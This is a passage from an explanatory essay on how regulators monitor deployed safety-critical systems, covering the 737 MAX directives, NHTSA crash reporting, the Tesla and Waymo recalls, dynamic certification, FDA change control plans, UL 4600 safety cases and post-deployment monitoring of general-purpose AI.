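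This order was quick and cheap, and an inspector could check compliance by opening the manual. But it left the software unchanged, and it worked only if crews recognised the problem in time while several alarms were going off. The directive did not require any test of whether ordinary crews could do that.

Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would respond quickly enough to a false activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software. During development, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to one in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The House Committee found that Boeing had withheld this from the FAA.

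### An estimate of 15 more crashes

The FAA then estimated the remaining risk in an assessment dated 3 December 2018, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reports that the FAA projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if Boeing did not fix MCAS. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA had assumed 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react within ten seconds.

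The fifteen estimated crashes were spread over decades. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, the estimate comes to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 MAXs were in service that winter, so the expected number of crashes over four months was about 0.012, or a chance of just over 1%. On these figures, letting the aircraft fly for a few more months while Boeing continued working on new software was defensible.

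The figures depended almost entirely on the assumption about crews. If 15 crashes would result from 1 crew in 100 failing, the FAA was expecting about 1,500 false activations over the life of the fleet. If 1 crew in 10 failed, the same number of activations would cause 150 crashes. By December 2018, investigators knew of two flights on which a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, one of which had crashed and the other of which had needed an extra pilot. If half of all crews failed, the expected number of crashes over four months would be about 0.6, and few people would have let the aircraft fly.

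Two flights are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and neither crew had seen the directive. But the FAA had no field evidence for its 99%, and simulator tests could have provided some evidence. By the zero-failure bound, about 300 crews would have to be tested without a failure to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of crews respond in time. Far fewer crews are needed to discover that the assumption is badly wrong. If 30% of crews failed, a test of ten crews would include at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 10% of the time if the FAA's assumption were right.

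### The second crash and the return to service

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. The crew used the switches that disconnected the trim motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They reconnected the motor, and the flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. US accident investigators later complained that their Ethiopian counterparts had paid too little attention to the crew's mistakes, such as leaving the engines at high thrust. The criticism may be fair, but a safety order for airlines worldwide has to work for crews who make mistakes.

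China grounded the MAX the next day, and most other countries soon followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage had suggested a link with the Lion Air crash. The committee's chair accused the agency of having "rolled the dice" with passengers' lives, as quoted in PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* (2019). In testimony to Congress that May, *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the FAA defended its approach as data-driven and pointed out that only one airline passenger had died in over 90 million US flights in ten years. Such an impressive record also means that the loss of a nearly new aircraft was already a strong signal.

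Congress later ordered a review of how the FAA estimates risk. The National Academies carried it out and made 13 recommendations. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the reviewers, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020 with a new directive. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its operator had to install new software, move some wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. The new MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The European regulator let the MAX return in January 2021 on similar terms. The FAA later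 arranged to receive satellite tracking data so that it could look for abnormal MAX flights and check the remedy in use.

The 2018 directive had asked pilots to cope with the fault, whereas the 2020 directive stopped a single sensor from causing it.

### The US crash-reporting order

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no federal regulator approves a driving system before sale. NHTSA acts mainly by investigating defects afterwards. It can order a recall, but companies usually start one themselves, often during an investigation.

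Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), runs until April 2028. It covers driverless systems as well as driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so it cannot leave out a crash because the system handed back control at the last moment. The deadline depends on the severity:

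- Within five days of learning of the crash, if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deployed. For driverless systems, this also applies if a vehicle had to be towed.
- By the 15th of the next month, for other crashes of driverless systems with more than $1,000 of damage. Smaller damage counts too if the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved.

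A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

The order works well for single serious events. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and sent the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation.

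Lin and colleagues pointed out that the reports lack the mileage needed to compare companies. The reports also make companies with good data connections look worse, as NHTSA explains in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. One learns of all 100 from its cars. The other relies on owners to tell it and hears of only 40, so it looks safer despite having had just as many crashes.

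In 2026, several organisations asked NHTSA to change the order. NHTSA refused that May in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), describing the order as an early-warning mechanism that is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It argued that reporting mileage would add to the burden and that it can request mileage when it investigates. The burden argument is reasonable for privately owned cars with poor data connections but weak for robotaxi companies, which know their mileage and could report it as one number a month. Carmakers might even benefit, since their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, has complained that the data lack this context. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and could reconsider mileage then.

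It also declined to require reports of near misses. At the time, it was investigating Waymo robotaxis that had driven past stopped school buses without hitting anyone. The order did not require Waymo to report these incidents.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to stay attentive. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the US, and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver's attention.

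NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused Autopilot. It also found that Tesla mostly received data only from crashes in which an airbag or similar device had gone off, and that airbags go off in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. Tesla was therefore missing data on many crashes, even though its cars were connected.

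On the same day, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy is good enough. It had learned of 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. In some of NHTSA's tests, the warnings to drivers began no earlier than before.

Those 20 crashes do not show whether the update helped. To judge that, NHTSA also needs to know how often similar crashes happened before it and how much people used Autopilot in each period. In May 2024, the agency asked Tesla for data from before and after the update. The inquiry was still open in 2025, more than a year after it began. The update is hard to judge partly because the recall set no targets for driver attention or crashes to measure it against.

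### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo on 17 October 2025 after a single television report. In September, a Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus and then driven around it while children were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency made good use of exposure data. It reasoned that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so there had probably been other such incidents.

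Waymo's field monitoring had already detected a first case of the problem on 22 September, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cause was a software release of 20 August that changed how the car predicted what other road users would do. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on.

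Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In an email on 24 November (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), an NHTSA official asked whether the company would file a recall and whether it would stop driving at school travel times, as the Austin school district had requested after documenting 19 violations. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles that all had the correction already.

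The violations continued. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB investigates US transport accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot issue orders.

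The recall remedy could not have prevented this, because it corrected how the car's software handled blocking the bus, and this time a person made the mistake. But the children faced the same danger. A company can comply fully with an order aimed at one cause while the behaviour continues for another reason.

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the software fix was complete. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March, and notes that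 the public cannot see the total number of incidents.

Without that number and the dates, the fact that most incidents came later is hard to interpret. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and the period since the correction includes about nine months of school. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 before the correction and 60 after it. If the 60 were spread evenly over the nine months, the monthly number fell by two thirds, from 20 to about 7. If they all came in the first two months, it rose by half, to 30 in those months. Waymo's figure is not a much better measure. The recall report listed 12 citations, but officials in Austin and Atlanta had documented 25 violations, so many violations evidently did not lead to a citation.

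### California's freeway ban

California requires a permit for driverless services, so it can act faster than NHTSA. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because they might drive into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. After freeway service resumed, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco.

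The state's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by changing Waymo's permit to ban its cars from freeways. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated incursions despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the incident on Highway 101. It nevertheless paused freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Days later, the company filed two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

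The ban is a well-chosen kind of order because it removes the cars from the conditions in which they fail, lets them work elsewhere, and makes it easy for anyone to see whether the company obeys. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo has corrected the problems. The state will then have to judge whether a new correction works better than the earlier ones, but it will have no new field data from the freeways while the cars are banned there. To collect some, it could first allow a small number of cars back with staff on board.

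### Monitoring duties outside the US

The UN's vehicle rules, which many countries apply, and the EU's rules both require manufacturers to get a regulator's approval before selling vehicles and to monitor them afterwards. Britain has passed a law with wider powers but has not yet put most of it into practice.

| Rules | Main duties once vehicles are in use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
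| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping | The manufacturer monitors and reports safety-critical incidents, and the car records when the system is on | In force since January 2021 |
| Draft UN regulation for automated driving in general | The manufacturer monitors its fleet, reports serious events promptly and sends regular summaries | Not in force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | The manufacturer reports serious events promptly and sends regular summaries | In force since September 2022 |
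| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Companies supply safety information, and the government monitors performance and publishes reports | Passed in May 2024, with full operation planned for the second half of 2027 |

A UN working group completed the draft regulation in January 2026, with a vote planned for June. Countries then have six months to object under the UN's procedure, so the regulation could not take effect before the end of the year.

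Unlike the others, the British law makes the government itself responsible for monitoring. It requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver Waymo compares its cars to. The government will be able to demand information, fine a company, and suspend or change its authorisation. Withholding safety information can be a crime, which might have deterred Cruise from leaving out of its reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find causes, without assigning blame. On paper, this is the most complete of the four sets of rules, but how well it works will depend on regulations and staff not yet in place.

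### Writing an order that field data can test

The Tesla and Waymo recalls described changes to software, and the 2018 directive described changes to a manual. A regulator could confirm that each company had made the change without learning whether the danger had gone. To find that out from field data, it needs an order that names a measurable behaviour, the conditions in which it applies, a threshold, a period and a duty to supply the data. An invented order about school buses might look like this:

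| Part | Text of the order |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | A car that meets a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm must stop, and stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is in |
| Conditions | All roads where the law requires drivers to stop, and all software versions, whether or not a remote worker advises the car |
| Threshold | No more than 2 failures in 6,300 encounters |
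| Period | The first 6,300 encounters from 1 February, to be complete by 30 April |
| Data | Every week, the company sends a log of all encounters with the time, place, software version and video. The regulator compares a random sample with recordings from cameras on school buses |

After a third failure, the fleet would have to stay off the road while school buses are running until the company made a further correction and the regulator allowed a new test.

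The threshold comes from the same formula as Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures. A fleet that fails once in 1,000 encounters would pass 5% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would pass 97% of the time. A stricter-looking rule of no failures in 3,000 encounters would protect children no better and would fail the second fleet more often. Each violation would still be illegal, and the police could still fine the company for it. If 3,000 cars each met a stopped school bus once every ten school days, the test would take about a month of school.

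The bus cameras are essential because a car that fails to recognise a school bus will not log the encounter. In the January incident in Austin, the remote worker told the car that this was not a school bus with active signals, so a log built from the car's own conclusions could have left out both the encounter and the failure. The company might also route its cars away from schools during the test, much as Volkswagen's engines emitted less during emissions tests. The regulator could detect this by comparing the number of logged encounters with earlier months.

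This kind of order suits behaviour that is common enough to count, but it would not have worked for crashes of the 737 MAX. Even to show that crashes were no more frequent than the FAA estimated, the 350 aircraft then in service would have had to fly for about 80 years without one. For such rare disasters, the regulator has to measure something that happens earlier and more often. In November 2018, the FAA could have ordered airlines to report every flight on which the two sensors disagreed or MCAS activated, and ordered Boeing to test the new procedure on ordinary crews in a simulator before anyone relied on it.

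## Can a certificate change as field evidence comes in?

Directives and recalls mostly leave the original approval in place and correct the product afterwards. A regulator could instead write the approval so that it widens or narrows as evidence arrives. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several ways of doing this, and medical regulators already use a limited version.

### Dynamic certification

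An ordinary certificate either approves a system or doesn't. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing it with a list of which uses are permitted in which contexts, which the regulator keeps revising. A drone might start with permission to deliver parcels in suburbs. If that goes well, the regulator adds city centres, and if drones start to fail in high winds, it withdraws permission to fly on windy days. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving had much the same form, although the state imposed it as an emergency measure.

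The developer begins by describing the system's modules, the contexts in which it should work, the behaviour that counts as success in each context, and the variations in its surroundings that it should tolerate. All of this stays open to revision, so the developer can respond to a bad result by adding a module as well as by giving up a context. Testing has three stages:

- Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or a similar setting. Engineers check that the modules work as intended and build a mathematical model of the system.
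- Transitional testing takes place in realistic conditions under close control, for instance in an industrial park with little public traffic. Testers deliberately create hard situations to find out where the system fails.
- In confirmatory testing, ordinary people use the system under heavy monitoring, but with no restrictions beyond those in the certificate. Testers measure its reliability and look for cases in which it works exactly as designed but the design is not what users want. They reduce the monitoring as they learn more.

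A developer can go back a stage at any time. Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated drone that needs a wireless connection. At each step, the drone loses the connection with probability p₁ and has to land on the spot, where it might hit a delivery robot. It regains the connection with probability p₂. If the developer assumes that p₁ and p₂ are equal, the model predicts that the drone will deliver its parcel without hitting the robot at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that they differ, the developer returns to the first stage and recalculates with both values.

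The certificate can then set a limit on something measurable, such as a p₁ of at most 0.15. Suppose drones make 20,000 moves in each of two districts and lose the connection 1,800 times in one and 3,600 times in the other. The rates are 9% and 18%. The second is above the limit, so the regulator removes that district from the list without waiting for an injury. The developer could get it back on the list by using a better radio or adding signal masts. Letting the drones land on flat roofs would also work, because they would then be safe whatever the two probabilities were, although they might have to wait there for a very long time.

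The limit is only as reliable as the model behind it. The example illustrates the idea but does not test it, because it has only one robot on a small grid, and a real regulator would not accept a drone that failed on 7% of its deliveries.

Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their scheme with drug approval, in which the FDA first allows limited use under careful oversight and permits wider use as evidence accumulates. They call drug approval an "existence proof" that certification in stages is possible, but don't claim that the FDA's procedures would work for software. They accept that any certificate may rest on wrong assumptions, and see continued testing as the advantage of their approach because it can expose those assumptions.

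The scheme may suit machines better than drugs in one respect, because a developer can program a drone not to take off outside its permitted area, whereas American doctors can prescribe a drug for purposes the FDA never approved.

### Changes approved in advance

The FDA lets manufacturers of AI medical devices get some future changes approved along with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. Congress explicitly authorised such plans in 2022, although the agency had already accepted some (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main approval routes.

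The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It asks for the same three parts as FDA's version of December 2024, which explains them at length:

- a description of each planned change and of how the device should perform afterwards
- a protocol for making and testing the change, which covers the data, the retraining, the pass mark and the way users get the update
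- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators coordinate their rules, published similar principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Under these principles, pass marks should be quantitative, statistically sound, suited to the risk and clinically meaningful, and the manufacturer must not release a change that misses them. All changes must stay within the device's original purpose. For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain a pneumonia detector on newer data so that it works for more of its intended patients, but could not use the plan to turn it into a cancer detector.

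The FDA wants the test data to be independent of the training data, and generally to come from different hospitals. The table shows how the FDA's rules apply to an invented program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The program's plan allows retraining on new scans if the new version passes a test on 2,000 scans.

| What the manufacturer does | What it needs from the FDA |
|---|---|
| Retrains the program, which passes the test | Nothing more. It records the change and informs users |
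| Retrains the program, which fails, and wants to release it anyway | Very likely a new submission |
| Tests the new version on only 500 scans | Very likely a new submission |
| Makes a significant change that the plan doesn't mention | A new submission |
| Lowers the pass mark in the plan | Usually a new submission, because the plan itself has changed |
| Makes a minor change that could not significantly affect safety | Nothing, with or without a plan |

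Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the current version of the guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new submission. Although the guidance is not binding, the underlying law is. In the 2024 version, the FDA warns that departing from an authorised plan would generally make a device illegal to sell, and that the agency could seize the device or go to court. A manufacturer does not break any rule by never making a planned change.

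Small losses can add up under a badly written plan. If a program detects 90% of pneumonia cases and the plan allows each update to be one percentage point worse than the version before it, ten updates could bring it down to 80%. Applying the same limit to a comparison with the originally approved version would keep it at 89% or above. IMDRF recommends assessing each change against the unmodified software and monitoring the cumulative effect. US law has a similar safeguard for manufacturers who seek approval by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

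A manufacturer could also pass by luck if it retrains and tests enough times. If a retrained version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing, a manufacturer that tests 20 such versions has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each one.

A change control plan is much narrower than dynamic certification. It lets a manufacturer respond quickly to field data, for instance by retraining a program after hospitals buy new scanners. But it sets conditions for releasing updates, and if a released version performs badly, the regulator must still use a recall or a similar order.

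### Safety cases that field data can defeat

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, ties approval more closely to field results. It calls for the developer to provide a safety case, a structured argument that uses specific claims, backed by evidence, to show that the product is acceptably safe. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which attach a measurement and a threshold to each claim they cover, so that a field result beyond the threshold counts against the claim.

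Building an indicator starts with turning a broad aim into something measurable. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can compare its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that its laser detects. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second, takes a quarter of a second to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs

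2 × 0.25 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.5 metres

to stop. The safety case might therefore claim that the robot detects people while they are at least 1.5 metres away, with no more than one late detection in 10,000 encounters. Here are three possible results after 30,000 encounters, with cameras on the ceiling as an independent check:

| Field result | What it does to the safety case |
|---|---|
| No late detections | Supports the claim. A robot exactly at the limit would do this well only 5% of the time |
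| 12 late detections and no collisions | Defeats the claim, because the rate is four times the limit |
| No late detections, but worn brakes slow the robot at only 1 metre per second squared | Supports the claim but defeats the argument, because the robot now needs 2.5 metres to stop |

Twelve late detections mean the safety case has failed, even though nobody was hurt. If 11 of them happened in one aisle where shiny packaging interferes with the laser, the regulator could withdraw permission for that aisle only. The worn brakes show that the safety case also needs an indicator for each assumption it depends on.

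This is harder for a car. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a simple laser signal cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and that a car that stopped for everything would be of little use. Distinguishing them takes machine learning, which is the component the indicator is supposed to check.

UL 4600 leaves the thresholds to the developer, so a safety case can look rigorous and still allow too much risk. An independent assessor can object to a weak threshold, but someone outside the company should probably set the most important ones.

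The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed something similar for machine learning, called continuous safety assessment, in a 2024 concept paper. Before approval, the applicant decides which data to record in service and sets target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that the design assumptions still hold. For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, the target might be to detect the runway in time on 99% of approaches in any three-month period, with an investigation if the figure falls below 98%. The paper covers only models that stay fixed in service. Engineers can use the data to improve the model, but the new version is a design change, and the developer has to show it is safe before it flies.

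The conditions in which a system may operate could also change with the data. The kernel method in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* can redraw the boundary of those conditions as records arrive. But the boundary does not depend on how often the system has encountered given conditions, so one acceptable flight in freezing rain would extend it as far as a thousand identical ones. Before using such a boundary in a certificate, a regulator would need to require a minimum number of acceptable flights in each range of conditions.

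*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving specifications version numbers and updating them together with the model, its training data and the evidence from use. It lists certification over a system's whole life as an open research problem. This is difficult largely because the evidence and the system keep changing at different speeds.

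### Does evidence about version 1 count for version 2?

The strictest answer is no. Under a full reset, the count of miles or patients without a problem goes back to zero with every release. The argument is that retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, including inputs unrelated to the update's purpose. The rule is also easy to apply and hard to game.

If the evidence starts over with each update, a frequently updated system never builds up a record. A robotaxi company would have to freeze its software for about half a year to show that it matches the human benchmark for fatal crashes, even if nobody died. Worse, a manufacturer that had nearly finished such a test would have a reason to postpone a safety fix.

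Partial credit avoids this by carrying over the evidence about parts that have not changed. If an update affects only a car's route planning, the earlier evidence about its emergency brake still applies. The FDA already does something like this with written submissions. Manufacturers can refer to earlier submissions for unchanged content, and the agency concentrates its review on what has changed most. But an unchanged part can fail when it receives different inputs. For example, Waymo's rule against blocking buses became dangerous around school buses after a software release changed the car's predictions about other road users.

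It seems safer to give credit for unchanged behaviour than for unchanged parts. The manufacturer can run both versions on recorded trips and find the share d on which they behave differently. Where they behave the same, version 2 fails only if version 1 does. The failure rate of version 2 is therefore at most

p₁ + d × q,

where p₁ is the failure rate of version 1 and q is the failure rate of version 2 on the trips where the two differ.

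For example, 30,000 clean trips might have shown that a delivery robot's first version fails on fewer than 1 trip in 10,000. If the second version behaves differently on 1 trip in 1,000 and nothing is known about how it does on those, the limit is 11 failures in 10,000. But 150 clean tests on trips of that kind would show that q is below 2%, which brings the limit down to 1.2 in 10,000. The manufacturer has run 150 new tests instead of 30,000. (Each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, so the combined one holds with at least 90%, treating d as known.)

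The calculation assumes that future trips will resemble the recorded ones. Recordings also do not show how other drivers would react to a change in the system. If version 2 brakes earlier, the driver behind would respond differently, and the manufacturer would have to test the rest of the trip in simulation or on a real road. If retraining noticeably changes the system's behaviour on almost every trip, d is close to 1 and nearly all the credit disappears. A full reset is then justified, and the manufacturer can show this by measuring d.

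Staged release limits how many people a bad version can reach. The company installs the new version on 1% of its vehicles, compares them with the rest over the same weeks and on similar routes, and installs it on more only if the results are good. Because both versions drive in the same weather and traffic, the comparison is fairer than one between this year and last year.

However, a small first stage limits the evidence as much as the harm. In a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week, 1% of the cars cover 50,000 miles. If the new version tripled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 2 per million miles, releasing it everywhere would lead to about 10 such crashes in the first week instead of 3 or 4. The expected number in the first stage is only 0.1, so the company would most likely see none and proceed to the next stage. It needs to track a more common event, such as hard braking. If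 cars normally brake hard once every 1,000 miles, a doubling would produce about 100 events that week instead of 50.

Staged release is worthwhile for almost any update because it can catch major faults before most of the fleet has the update, but several weeks without a crash in 1% of a fleet should not count as proof of safety. When an update is small, the behavioural comparison can supply much of the missing evidence. For a thoroughly retrained system, the regulator has little choice but to start accumulating field evidence again from zero and keep the early stages small.

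Many versions of a program can also be in use at once. IMDRF envisages plans that let a program adapt to each hospital, or even to each patient, although some countries may not allow this. Two hundred hospitals could then be running 200 different versions, and a regulator could no longer pool their error rates as though they came from a single program.

### Early users, slow withdrawals and small staffs

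One objection to all these schemes is that the first users bear the risk while the regulator learns. Bakirtzis and colleagues want safe operation at every stage, partly because even a harmless collision in early testing could delay approval. A one-time approval also exposes its first users to whatever the tests missed, usually with less monitoring.

That answers the objection for people who choose to use the system, but less well for everyone else. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a test vehicle hasn't consented to the risk the way a volunteer in a drug trial has. A regulator can reduce this unfairness by keeping deliberately hard tests on closed sites, capping the mileage of each stage, and making the manufacturer compensate anyone injured, whether or not fault is proven. Some unfairness will remain, because people in the first city to get the vehicles are exposed to the risk before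 anyone else.

Another objection is that regulators find it hard to withdraw an approval once they have granted it. This has happened with drugs, whose approval process is the model for dynamic certification. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on preliminary evidence and required a further trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, yet the drug stayed on the market until 2023. By then doctors and patients were used to it, and the company had a strong incentive to contest its withdrawal.

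A certificate that expires unless renewed would help, because the manufacturer would then have to show that the system is safe enough and would no longer gain from delay. Fixing the thresholds in advance would leave less to argue about. A regulator may also be more willing to remove one context from a list than to ban a product, because it is a smaller step. Congress evidently saw the problem in drug regulation, since the 2022 law that authorised change control plans also gave the FDA a faster way to withdraw drugs approved on preliminary evidence.

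The shortage of staff is harder to answer. IMDRF concedes that plans make submissions more complex to prepare and review, and that some regulators must meet the same legal deadline whether or not a submission includes a plan. It argues that plans save effort later. For example, if a plan adds half a review's work and replaces three later submissions, the regulator saves two and a half reviews. IMDRF gives no figures of its own, and the saving disappears if the manufacturer never makes the changes or soon needs a different plan. IMDRF suggests limiting plans to a few changes and talking to the regulator early.

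Part of the saving also comes from the FDA checking less. Under an authorised plan, the manufacturer runs the tests, decides whether the update has passed and files the results in its own records. Unless the FDA inspects those records, it is relying on the manufacturer's judgement of its own update. Inspecting a random sample of updates would cost far less than reviewing them all, and manufacturers would have good reason to test every update properly because they wouldn't know which ones the FDA would pick.

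## Can the same supervision work for general-purpose AI?

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, screen job applications and answer questions about medicines. Other companies build products on it, and its developer may know little about how people use them. Incident reports, exposure figures and random sampling carry over to these models fairly well. Checking conformance is much harder, because nobody can write down everything the model is supposed to do.

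### What is different

Risk management normally starts from a product's intended use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that standards bodies wrote most AI risk standards for narrow systems, before general-purpose models appeared. What such a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the product around it, so the developer cannot list its operating conditions in advance. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

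General-purpose AI also lacks a precise specification. An insulin pump's specification can state how much insulin to deliver at each glucose level. Some AI developers publish long documents about how their models should behave, but these are written in ordinary language, and applying them takes judgement. For example, an analyst cannot tell from the wording alone which of two answers breaks an instruction to be careful with medical questions.

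The traces are private conversations, which may contain a diagnosis, an employer's secrets or an account of a failing marriage. They are harder to anonymise than a pump's readings, because the text itself may identify the writer.

Harm from general-purpose AI also tends to appear where the developer can't see it. If a fraudster asks a model for a polite email about an unpaid invoice, the developer has a record of an innocent-looking request and the victim has an email that could have come from anyone, so neither can connect the two. Harm from an artificial pancreas is easier to trace because the person whose blood sugar falls is the one wearing the device.

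Updates are frequent. The developer retrains the model, and companies that use it rewrite its standing instructions or give it access to the web. A product can therefore start to behave differently even though the model has not changed, so a regulator needs a version number for the product as well as for the model.

### Three kinds of data

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the data a government might want by who holds it. The developer trains the model, a host runs it on its servers, and an application developer builds the product that people use. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT. Mistral developed its Large model, but Microsoft hosted it and other companies built applications on it.

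| Kind of data | Who usually holds it | What a government could request | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and use | Hosts | Total use, use by industry and region, hours of downtime | Competitors could learn where the market has gaps |
| Application use | Application developers | Purposes of requests, use of tools such as web browsers, anonymised chat logs from users who consent | Privacy, and users who know they are sharing their logs may behave differently |
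| Incidents and impacts | Often no single company | Incident reports, numbers of refused requests and closed accounts | Cost, disagreement over what counts as an incident, and information that helps attackers |

The paper's main argument is that linking these data makes them much more useful. Suppose complaints about dangerous medical advice from chatbots rise from 20 a month to 60. If the hosts' figures show that medical questions rose from 10 million to 40 million, the complaint rate fell from 2 per million to 1.5. If questions rose only to 12 million, the rate rose to 5 per million. Application data might then show that most of the new complaints came from one product whose developer had removed a warning.

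Governments could ask companies for such figures or require companies to provide them. Voluntary requests are quicker and more flexible, but the most cooperative companies would supply most of the data, and they may not be typical. Stein and colleagues cite a 2017 British law as a model for compulsory reporting. It lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer its surveys. Total use in each industry seems a sensible first request, because it reveals nothing about individual users and would let regulators convert later incident counts into rates.

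Statistics on misuse are harder to interpret. If a company closes twice as many accounts as last year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become better at finding it. Publishing the figure could reward companies for looking less hard. A regulator could estimate the true amount of misuse by sending forbidden requests of its own and counting how many the company's filters catch. If they catch 40 out of 100, then 800 caught requests from users suggest about 2,000 attempts, provided the test requests resemble those from users.

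None of this works well for a model whose weights anyone can download. Large cloud companies host many copies and could supply figures, but when someone runs a copy on a private computer, nobody else has a record of its use. For those private copies, a regulator has to rely on evidence of harm.

### What developers must report

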